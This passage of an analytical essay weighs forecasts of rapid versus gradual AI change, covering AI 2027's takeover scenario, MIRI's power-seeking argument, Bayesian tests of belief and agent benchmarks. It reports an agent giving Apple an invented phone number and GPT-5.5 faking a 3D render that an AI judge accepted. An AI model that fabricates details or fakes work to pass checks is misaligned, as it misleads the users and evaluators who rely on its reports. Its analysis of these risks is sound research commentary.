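The two remaining objections to optimism matter most for AI. The first is that technology alone is not enough, because people can use it for good or ill. Danaher agrees, and adds that markets select profitable ideas and democracies select popular ones, but neither specifically selects ideas that make life better. The second is that optimism about the future is irrational, because nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead. Danaher thinks this objection is in a sense impossible to refute, but notes that it counts equally against pessimists.

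Danaher concludes that strong optimism is indefensible and defends a modest version, in which technology might help the good to prevail, depending partly on what people do together. He argues that people are more likely to act if they believe they can succeed, so they should cultivate that belief and act on it. He cites studies in which people with HIV or breast cancer tended to do better if they believed in their own ability to affect the outcome. But individual patients are very different from whole societies. Confidence may lead patients to look after their health, but confidence in AI could as easily make a government careless as lead it to build better institutions.

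This modest optimism is compatible with realism. Someone could expect AI to spread slowly, think the outcome depends on institutions, and still believe people can make it turn out well. Andreessen's claim that more technology can solve any material problem is much stronger, and a realist would reject it.

### Losing control of AI

The fear that AI will escape human control starts from forecasts much like Amodei's. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had, and illustrates this with a detailed story about a fictional company called OpenBrain.

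The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on a superhuman coder, which co-author Eli Lifland described on a Lawfare podcast as an AI that matches the best human programmer but works much faster and more cheaply. Such coders speed up research on AI itself. By mid-2027 in the story, AI does most of OpenBrain's research and makes progress ten times as fast. This leads to Agent-4, an AI better at research than any human, and then to superintelligence. An arms race discourages anyone from slowing down, while OpenBrain's attempts to give its AI the right goals become less and less reliable. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reported that Kokotajlo expected the superhuman coder in early 2027 if trends continued.

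Predicting disaster from superintelligence requires a further argument. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) identifies one in a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI. MIRI argues that an AI whose goals differed from ours would probably seek control and resources, because these help with almost any goal, and could destroy humanity on purpose or as a side effect.

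*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the race continues and can end with AI taking over. In the other, a slowdown leads to a more controlled outcome. The dates were not meant to be certain. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, gave about even odds that 2027 would end without even a superhuman coder, according to *AI 2027 vs. Reality*.

A chain like this can be less likely than it sounds. If it has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the probability of the whole chain is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. However, a catastrophe could also happen by another route, so doubts about one step don't remove the danger.

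An optimist could accept most of these steps too. *AI 2027* cites predictions by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that AGI would arrive within five years. Optimists and pessimists of this kind disagree about whether people will stay in control, and one person can feel both hope and fear. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a sequel in which Amodei warns that governments, companies and the public vastly underestimate the risks, though he still expects humans to get through the transition. A realist disagrees with both at a much earlier step, about whether automated research in a laboratory would transform the world within a few years.

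### Harm from the AI that already exists

Watters (2026) attacks both the forecasts of catastrophe and the realists' alternative in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, gave it as a talk on 23 November 2026. She accuses "doomers" of exaggerating what AI can do and ignoring society's ability to respond, which is close to what realists say. But she also objects to the word "normal" because she thinks it makes AI look like one more step in an inevitable march of progress, which people may as well accept.

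Watters draws on the historian David Noble, who wrote about automation in postwar American industry. Noble argued that engineers have to satisfy the companies and government agencies with the power to support their work, so they are not independent agents of progress. If that is true of AI, its present form reflects the interests of powerful people, and everyone else can refuse it.

She also asks why Narayanan and Kapoor went from writing about "snake oil" to calling AI "normal", and wonders whether people have grown used to deception, though she admits this may be ungenerous. A simpler explanation is that their focus changed. The book was about products that don't work as advertised, while *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a deliberate shift from AI's present effects to the medium term. Her claim that AI still doesn't work as advertised is too sweeping after the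 mathematical results of 2026.

But Watters thinks AI is a problem whether or not it works. Her complaint about the word has some basis. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with boosters that AI "is not going away". They stress human choice, but mostly about how to use AI, while Watters wants people to be able to choose not to use it at all.

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, has made refusal part of its research philosophy. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, DAIR wants technology to serve marginalised communities and wants them to help create it, and it would refuse harmful systems even if they were technically feasible. Such critics worry about harms including surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers. None of these requires superhuman AI, so slow progress would do little to ease their concerns.

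Oldenburg and Papyshev say that critics of present harms can slip into fatalism, treating the harms as too deeply rooted for regulation to help. But they also credit these critics with influencing the European Union's AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with fatalism. The charge doesn't fit DAIR either, because DAIR thinks people can reshape AI or reject it. Danaher distinguishes pessimists, who think the bad outweighs the good, from fatalists, who think people can't change the outcome. A realist can accept all the evidence of present harm and still disagree with Watters about whether better rules would let the benefits outweigh the harm.

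### Is the argument really about history?

Many optimists and pessimists both expect AI to transform society soon, so the deepest division is between them and the people who doubt it will. Fisher and Severini trace this division to three questions: whether a machine can be intelligent and whether we could tell, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress tends to speed up, stay steady or slow down. They argue that science cannot prove an answer to any of these, so they consider the dispute mainly historical and philosophical.

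People have drawn opposite conclusions from similar data about technological progress. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would become almost vertical by 2025. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a similar argument from computer chips. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve, but thinks new technologies take over in time to keep overall progress exponential. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, expects overall progress to level off, as individual technologies do. The early part of an S-curve is almost exactly exponential, so it is hard to tell from early data who is right.

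Later data can test a forecast of where growth will level off. Modis fitted an S-curve to early internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini report that about 92% of Americans now use the internet and that the share is still growing.

Economic evidence can also support either side. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If twice the effort brings twice the progress, society has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep the same pace. That favours the skeptics. But a tenfold increase in effort, or about 3.3 doublings, would make up for roughly 43 years of decline. Finding out whether AI can provide such an increase requires evidence about AI itself.

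Fisher and Severini also argue that believers in transformation have the heavy burden of showing that technology will keep advancing exponentially. This is a fair point about Kurzweil, but the scenario in *AI 2027* requires only a few years of rapid progress, if AI can automate AI research. The question about machine intelligence also matters less than it did, since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks.

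theahura goes to the other extreme and says the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can do everything a person can. That leaves out the realists' main point, which is that even very capable AI may spread slowly. History gives people a sensible starting expectation about this, and Fisher and Severini are right that the two camps start from different ones. They go too far in concluding that technical questions don't decide the debate. If an AI learned a new office job as quickly as a person does, for instance, someone who expected a slow transition because of electricity would have good reason to reconsider.

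Their warning about competition is stronger. They argue that companies and governments that believe AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, and may thereby make it inevitable. Danaher's modest optimist hopes belief will help people build good institutions, but here belief in inevitability makes it harder for people to slow down.

### Where the two sides part

In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a workshop with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, which both teams revised. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

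Both teams agree that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, which they define as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, just as well, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, when AI takes over one task, people can move to another, and the tasks still left to people limit the speed of the whole process. Strong AGI could take over those tasks too, so both teams agree that if someone develops and deploys it within a decade, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

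They disagree about how anyone could build it. *AI 2027* predicts that companies will do so by automating their own research, with median dates that then ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think the limit on the speed of learning from real use applies here too, so a laboratory can't build it alone. The teams also disagree about how much test scores exaggerate AI's usefulness. Both teams want controls that would work even if an AI had the wrong goals, but *AI 2027* predicts that such controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

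The agreement is partly true by definition. Strong AGI learns and adapts at least as well as the best humans, so anyone who has it has already overcome many of the usual obstacles to using AI. The harder cases come before strong AGI. One reader commenting on the essay asked what would happen if AI did 60 to 70% of the work of AI research but people still had to supply the new ideas. The definition doesn't answer that question. The *AI 2027* team adds in a note that AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

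It may also be hard to tell when the realists have been proved wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that people may not know whether someone has built AGI, even after it happens. If so, "strong AGI within a decade" is a poor test of the realists' view, and effects on work and the economy would be easier to check.

The joint essay doesn't represent every view in the wider debate. Both teams think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, which Watters and DAIR would dispute. Both also want independent audits of the most advanced AI systems, which Andreessen would probably see as an obstacle.

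These disagreements leave four cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change the mind of someone in the dispute:

1. Does AI that does well on tests also do well at real work? If it does, there is less reason to think that AI must learn slowly on the job.
2. Is AI changing the economy quickly or slowly? Realists expect companies and laws to hold it back even as the technology improves.
3. Would AI that speeds up AI research end the gradual pattern? *AI 2027* depends on this, and Narayanan and Kapoor allow that it might.
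4. Do institutions or the technology decide whether the effects are good? Andreessen trusts technology and markets, MIRI thinks a misaligned superintelligence would overpower any institution, and Watters doubts that the institutions now building AI will serve anyone but themselves.

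## What makes a test able to change a belief

Much of the evidence that each side cites on the four cruxes fits both views. Record revenue at an AI company, for example, is about what you would expect whether AI will transform the economy in five years or in thirty. Evidence should change a belief only to the extent that it was more likely under one view than the other. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the change.

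### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 30% means odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or 3 to 7. After an observation:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if one view is true than if its rival is.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone gives a 30% chance to rapid change, in which AI transforms the economy within ten years, and a 70% chance to gradual change over several decades. They decide to watch for whether, by the end of next year, a large company will have let AI agents run its travel desk for six months with nobody checking the bookings. They think this has a 60% chance of happening if change is going to be rapid and a 15% chance if it is going to be gradual.

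The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.15 = 4. If the result appears, the odds go from 3:7 to 12:7, so belief in rapid change rises to 12/19, or about 63%. If the deadline passes without it, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.47, and the belief falls to about 17%. It may be easier to see this by counting 1,000 imaginary cases:

| | Result appears | Result does not appear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change is rapid | 180 | 120 | 300 |
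| Change is gradual | 105 | 595 | 700 |
| Total | 285 | 715 | 1,000 |

The result appears in 285 cases, and change is rapid in 180 of those (63%). It does not appear in the other 715, and change is rapid in 120 of those (17%).

Before the deadline, this person has a 28.5% chance of ending up at 63% and a 71.5% chance of ending up at 17%. The average, weighted by those chances, is 30%, which is where they started. This is true of any test, so nobody can expect a test to raise or lower their belief on average. Someone who is sure that next year's models will convince them that change will be rapid should raise their belief today. The two possible moves can still differ in size. In this example, the belief will probably fall by 13 points, but it could rise by 33.

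A weak test barely changes a belief. If a result has a probability of 0.5 on the rapid view and 0.45 on the gradual view, the ratio is about 1.1. Someone who gives the rapid view a 30% chance should move to 32% if the result appears and to 28% if it doesn't. A lot of AI news, even exciting news, is probably weak evidence of this kind.

Adding up many results can overstate the evidence, because they may not be independent. Suppose a second company hands over its travel desk too. If this were a separate test of the same strength, the two ratios would multiply to 16 and the belief would reach 87%. But if both companies bought the same software, the first success would make the second likely on either view. Say the second then had a probability of 0.9 if change is rapid and 0.75 if it is gradual. Its ratio would be only 1.2, and the belief would rise from 63% to 67%.

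The arithmetic is easy, but nobody knows the true values of numbers like 0.6 and 0.15. They are conditional forecasts, or forecasts of one thing assuming another is true. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the field's unsolved problems, even though AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

The starting belief is uncertain too. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that our uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, so a single probability can mislead. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on up to three others that you haven't seen. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6.

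A simple response is to calculate the result for both a low and a high starting belief. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a belief of 1/6 (17%) to 44%, and one of 4/6 (67%) to 89%. Two people who started with these beliefs would still disagree, but both should have become much more confident.

### What a good test needs

A good test is stated beforehand. If 20 unrelated results each have a 0.15 chance of appearing when change is gradual, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%. Someone who waits for one to appear and then calls it the crucial sign has learned almost nothing, because they were nearly certain to find one whether or not change is gradual. If they had named that result in advance, its appearance would have been much stronger evidence.

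A test also needs a date. Without one, a supporter can always say "not yet", so the prediction can succeed but never fail. Each year without the result should lower confidence in the belief a little, but nobody can say by how much unless the prediction included some idea of when to expect the result.

The result must also be more likely if one view is true than if the other is, and many proposed tests don't meet this condition. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) offers five tests of whether AI continues earlier technological revolutions or breaks with them. Under one, AI remains "normal" as long as simple scaling models, which predict performance from resources such as computing power, keep working. But progress could follow a predictable curve all the way to an AI that replaces most workers, so a smooth curve is likely under both views. Another test is whether labour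 markets, schools and law adapt "within years" or are overwhelmed "within months". This test separates the two views, but Makrehchi gives no date or threshold, and a school system can always be adapting in some ways and struggling in others.

Finally, the result has to come early enough for people to act on it, and national statistics come too late. Productivity is a lagging indicator, meaning that it moves only after the change it records. Electricity, for example, produced a surge in productivity only after factories had changed. If AI were going to transform the economy by 2035, national productivity in 2026 might still look ordinary, just as it would if the change were going to take 50 years. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1 while there is time to prepare. If the economy later grew by 20% in a year, the ratio would be enormous, but the transformation would already be under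 way.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by people. They warn that even annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. They want governments to choose concrete triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both come much earlier than a change in national output, though people could disagree about what counts as "substantially". Economic data can still arrive in time for some decisions. Sarma and colleagues see a use for it in programmes to help workers, which can respond to job losses as they appear.

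### How to explain a failure away

Even a test with all these qualities can fail to change someone's mind, because a big theory yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, which are extra claims about the circumstances. If the travel desk still has human staff at the deadline, someone who expects rapid change can say that AI companies had other priorities. Cotra suggested something like this in her debate with Narayanan, saying that companies might not bother to build a great personal assistant now because it will be much easier after AI has sped up their research. If the agents succeed, a realist can say that booking travel turned out to be unusually easy.

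Either excuse may be true, but anyone who uses one to soften a failure should also accept that a success would have counted for less. Suppose the person in the example had thought from the start that, even if change was going to be rapid, there was an even chance that no company would bother with travel. Then the probability of success on the rapid view was 0.3, not 0.6, and the likelihood ratio was 2. Failure would take them from 30% to only 26%, but success would take them to only 46%. A realist who thinks travel is easy has to raise the 0.15 in the same way. The problem arises when people bring up the excuse only after the result has gone against them.

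Consciousness researchers have faced a related difficulty. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes a project in which supporters of rival theories designed experiments together. A theory with little bearing on an experiment needs extra assumptions to yield a prediction, so its supporters have little confidence in the prediction. Looking for a test for which every theory yields a prediction can also lead to a compromise that tests only the peripheral claims of each. Similarly, both sides of the debate about AI might agree to bet on next year's test scores because scores are easy to check, even though the realist's claim is about what happens after a high score.

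### A thesis that is almost a tautology

A critic could make the more serious complaint that Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is impossible to refute. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that it is "almost tautological" for many readers, and a tautology is true whatever happens, so no evidence can count for or against it. They add that the core of the thesis is their account of how technology affects society, not any particular effect that AI might have.

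They reply that the rival worldview seems just as obvious to the people who hold it. Someone who assumes that a much smarter being gets its way will find the danger of superintelligence almost self-evident. The two worldviews contradict each other, so at least one must be false, however obvious it seems. This is a fair reply to the charge of emptiness, but it gives no way to find out which one is false.

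Narayanan had offered a method a few months earlier, in the debate with Cotra. He complained that AI forecasters concentrate on very narrow questions because those have clear yes-or-no answers. He would prefer to compare whole worldviews by listing indicators, collecting data on them, and using human judgement to decide which worldview fits the data better. He said the claim that the outside world limits the speed of AI development is too imprecise for a forecasting website, but "that doesn't mean it isn't testable". He also named several observations that would change his mind, including some about AI agents and how AI companies use their own systems.

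So the charge that the thesis can't fail is wrong, at least as Narayanan defends it. Several indicators are also harder to explain away than one, since each failure needs its own excuse. The weak point is the human judgement. According to the guide, the two sides disagree even about what they can observe now, such as how fast AI is spreading, and each side "seems to be getting more certain" as data comes in. If they judge the indicators themselves, each may well conclude that it was right. It would help if they agreed beforehand on the indicators, the dates and an outside judge.

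Recent results already raise some doubt about Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting. They reasoned that a trained team with simple tools can already get nearly all the accuracy the available information allows. Alexander reports that by November 2026, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on traditional questions. A tie fits Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning well, because AI that caught up with people would have little room to pull ahead, but a large and lasting lead would not. The prediction has no date and no numerical threshold for "meaningfully", so they could dispute for some time whether a lead is large enough to count.

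They also wrote that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong, because the parts of their worldview depend on each other. A clear failure on a central indicator should therefore lower confidence in the rest. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system that shows when agents have crossed thresholds for large real-world effects. They expect such crossings to challenge their thesis much more than any product launch has.

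In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) list results that would make them retract their claims. Both work at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They argue that AI agents fail at long tasks largely because websites and business software are unreliable. If each step of a task succeeds with probability δ, independently of the others, the chance of completing k steps at the first attempt is at most δᵏ. With δ = 0.9, that limit is about 53% for a six-step purchase and 43% for an eight-step one.

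Ding and Wang promise to retract if working agents complete more than 90% of tasks with at least eight steps on the kind of business software common now. That would require each step to succeed about 98.7% of the time. They would take such a result as support for the view that better training can make agents cope with a messy world. They expect agents' success to jump once software becomes reliable enough and gives agents a way to check its answers, so they say gradual improvement would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology view over their own.

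These commitments are unusually clear, and the 90% threshold would be hard to dispute. But they have no deadline, so Ding and Wang never have to treat a lack of success as evidence either way. The 90% result would also matter to a realist, because companies could then use agents without first rebuilding their software, but would still have to reorganise people's work, which is slower.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

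In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on the question that divides them. It tried to find tests that people with opposite views of AI risk would both accept. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that left the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the other two were specialists. The 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists. People in the effective altruism movement referred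 them, as did staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

For eight weeks the sceptics and the concerned participants read, made forecasts and argued, in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Their main task was to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030 and have the largest expected effect on people's estimates.

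The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, but not necessarily because of the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants whose estimates fell, three attributed this to the new attention politicians and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups still disagreed, because each could summarise the other's case well.

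One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only 5%.

Bayes' rule suggests why the gap persisted. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely on the concerned view as on their own. One test with a likelihood ratio of 4 would not be enough, but four independent ones would, since 4⁴ is 256. Rosenberg and colleagues add that if a single question were expected to resolve most of the disagreement, the two groups would probably disagree less already. They also say they did not ask how the cruxes were related, so nobody knows how far several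 results together would move people.

The sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways, while the concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, the attempt to give AI the goals its designers intend. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects or from progress in many of its abilities. But they were asked about extinction, so someone who wants to know whether AI will change the economy gradually could still learn a lot from that evidence.

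The long-range forecasts bear more directly on the dispute over realism. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But the median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption, which realists share, that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

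Evidence may still change minds about AI. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, and although they had plenty of time to argue, very little new could happen in eight weeks. Scholars who have tried adversarial collaboration elsewhere report more change in beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey in which about 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

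The Forecasting Research Institute's later paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 against the outcomes of 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. According to the Longterm Wiki, superforecasters gave the AI advances that later happened an average probability of 9.7%, while specialists gave them 24.6%. This measure is a bit unfair to cautious forecasters, since someone who gave every advance a probability of 100% would get a perfect score. Still, the advances clearly surprised both groups, the superforecasters more than the specialists.

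The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* asks whether people who forecast well over five to eight years also have different views of the long-term risks. The question matters to a realist because the collaboration's sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Underestimating how fast AI's abilities would improve doesn't prove them wrong about its consequences a century later. The institute hopes to learn more about the link between short-term accuracy and long-term views after 2030.

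A newer project should show whether evidence changes people's minds when argument doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In June 2026, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported the first updates to a forecast panellists made the summer before. This is close to applying Bayes' rule, because the same people answered the same question again after a year of new results.

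### What the record of forecasts adds

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

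Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark that tests AI systems on a fixed set of hard mathematics problems. AI had already scored 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

The biggest forecasting error was in original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these problems. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

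Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. However, most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by this point.

A realist should raise their belief in rapid change after reading this, though by less than the number of misses suggests. Rapid change requires fast technical progress, but gradual change is compatible with either fast or slow progress. Suppose progress this fast had a probability of 0.9 on the rapid view and 0.5 on the gradual one. It would then be 1.8 times as likely on the rapid view, so a 30% belief in rapid change would rise to about 44%. The absence of large economic effects so far is nearly certain on the gradual view and perhaps 90% likely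 on the rapid one, which lowers the belief to about 41%.

Someone who chose other numbers would get another answer, but it would be hard to justify no change at all. It would also be wrong to apply the 1.8 again for every benchmark, because Todd says many of his forecasts were too low for the same reason: he didn't expect the faster trend that began in 2024 to continue.

Another scorecard, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, reports that the combined forecasts in a 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which analyses the same survey, says the survey's questions were meant to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, so it may have attracted people who already expected fast progress.

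The *AI 2027* team has graded itself too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, and they raised this to about 75% in July. They reached 65% by averaging the predictions by category, whereas the median over individual predictions was 84%. Even 65% is a good result for a scenario that many people considered extreme, though a realist can fairly point out that progress was still slower than the scenario.

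Kokotajlo's 2021 essay supports a different lesson, that the social effects of AI are hard to foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor, his opponents in the dispute, say the essay got the technology right but most of the social effects wrong, and he has accepted the criticism about social effects. Their guide gives other examples. Few people expected AI companions to become so common, or flattering chatbots to feed some users' delusions, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections did not materialise.

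This record gives a realist reason to take Kokotajlo's technical forecasts more seriously and his account of how society will react less seriously. The central mechanism of *AI 2027*, AI automating AI research, is mostly a technical forecast, the kind he has been good at. The record also counts against realists who are confident that change will take decades, because that is a forecast about society too, and nobody has shown much skill at those. A realist who gives rapid change a 5% chance is probably too sure of how companies and governments will behave, while one who gives it 30% has little reason to change that estimate because of the 2021 essay.

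## Whether AI that does well on tests also does well at real work

AI did better on benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 than most forecasters expected. A realist can accept those scores and still doubt that they show how useful AI is at work. In the joint essay in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that an AI might do better than any person on a benchmark for fixing software bugs and still be unable to start replacing software engineers. They also expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* team agreed that good scores overstate usefulness, but thought the gap was smaller. They regard some benchmarks as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research, including RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems.

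The speed limit argument, that agents must learn slowly on the job, depends on who is right about whether AI that does well on tests also does well at real work. Whether the gap between test performance and real work is shrinking matters at least as much as how wide it was in 2025.

### What a benchmark measures

A test has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. A written exam on the rules of the road has good construct validity as a test of whether someone knows the rules, but poor validity as a test of whether they can drive.

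SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, has a similar weakness. It gives an AI a report of a real bug in a program and counts the fix as correct if the program then passes automated tests. But Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that the programs' maintainers would reject many of the fixes that pass.

They give two reasons why test scores tend to overstate how useful AI is. First, a computer can grade only precisely defined tasks, and developers can train a model on exactly that kind of task by rewarding it whenever the grader accepts its answer. Some platforms that host benchmarks are also used for training. Second, real work is messier, because instructions are often incomplete and unexpected things happen.

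Benchmarks can also understate ability. An agent may fail because a website requires proof that its user is human, or because nobody will spend $1,000 on each of several hundred test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give an agent one long task in the real world, help it past incidental obstacles, and study the record of what it did. But researchers can't tell from a single run which of two models is better, and others can't repeat the run exactly.

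For their own first evaluation, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, the agent had to publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through a review. It built and submitted a breathing exercise app in 45 minutes for about $25, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent's two mistakes were losing track of login details it had been given, so that someone had to step in, and giving Apple an invented phone number. The researchers considered this so close to full automation that, a month before publishing, they warned Apple about a possible flood of spam apps. The result is some evidence against the view that agents do well only on artificial tests.

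The invented phone number also shows that an agent can succeed overall and still do something no competent employee would do. In February, the Berkman Klein Center (2026) reported that Kapoor and Narayanan want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

In a debate with Narayanan about this, Cotra questioned whether reliability is a separate problem. She suspected that AI lacks one or two skills, above all noticing and correcting its own errors and learning from a few examples. She argued that once AI has them, developers may not need huge amounts of data to make it reliable. Narayanan replied that a long delay seemed most likely to him but was "not logically required". Reliability should improve quite suddenly across many kinds of work if Cotra is right, and slowly, one kind of work at a time, if Narayanan is.

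### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built a benchmark from 240 paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The projects came mostly from freelancers, and each included a brief, the files the professional had worked from and the finished product. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours.

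An agent receives the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The Remote Labor Index tested AI agents on freelance projects. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. Many failures were basic. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files, 36% were incomplete and 46% were of poor quality. One agent made an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. Several of the agents used leading models that did well on exams and coding tests, so realists could fairly point to a wide gap between test results and real work.

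The rate then rose quickly. The later figures in this table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from one of the index's two makers, and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page:

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 | Mazeika and colleagues |
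| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

Better models explain only part of the rise. By 2026 the Center for AI Safety was also giving agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI as a critic. The critic reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The center found that agents usually overrate their own work and that the critic improved the results. This gives Cotra some support, because the same kind of checking helped with many kinds of project.

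The centre also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of the projects done by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, almost three times the 6.3% that people accepted. When asked to redesign a bathroom in 3D, GPT-5.5 produced a malformed model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the result. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and an AI that can't reliably operate the software will miss it.

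A realist who expected agents to need years of practice in each kind of work should count the rise from six successful projects to 99 in 13 months as strong evidence against that expectation. But Fable 5.2 still failed on 141 projects, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on only about 21%. The index also leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that requires interacting with a client or a team. In every project it includes, someone had already worked out what the client wanted and written it down.

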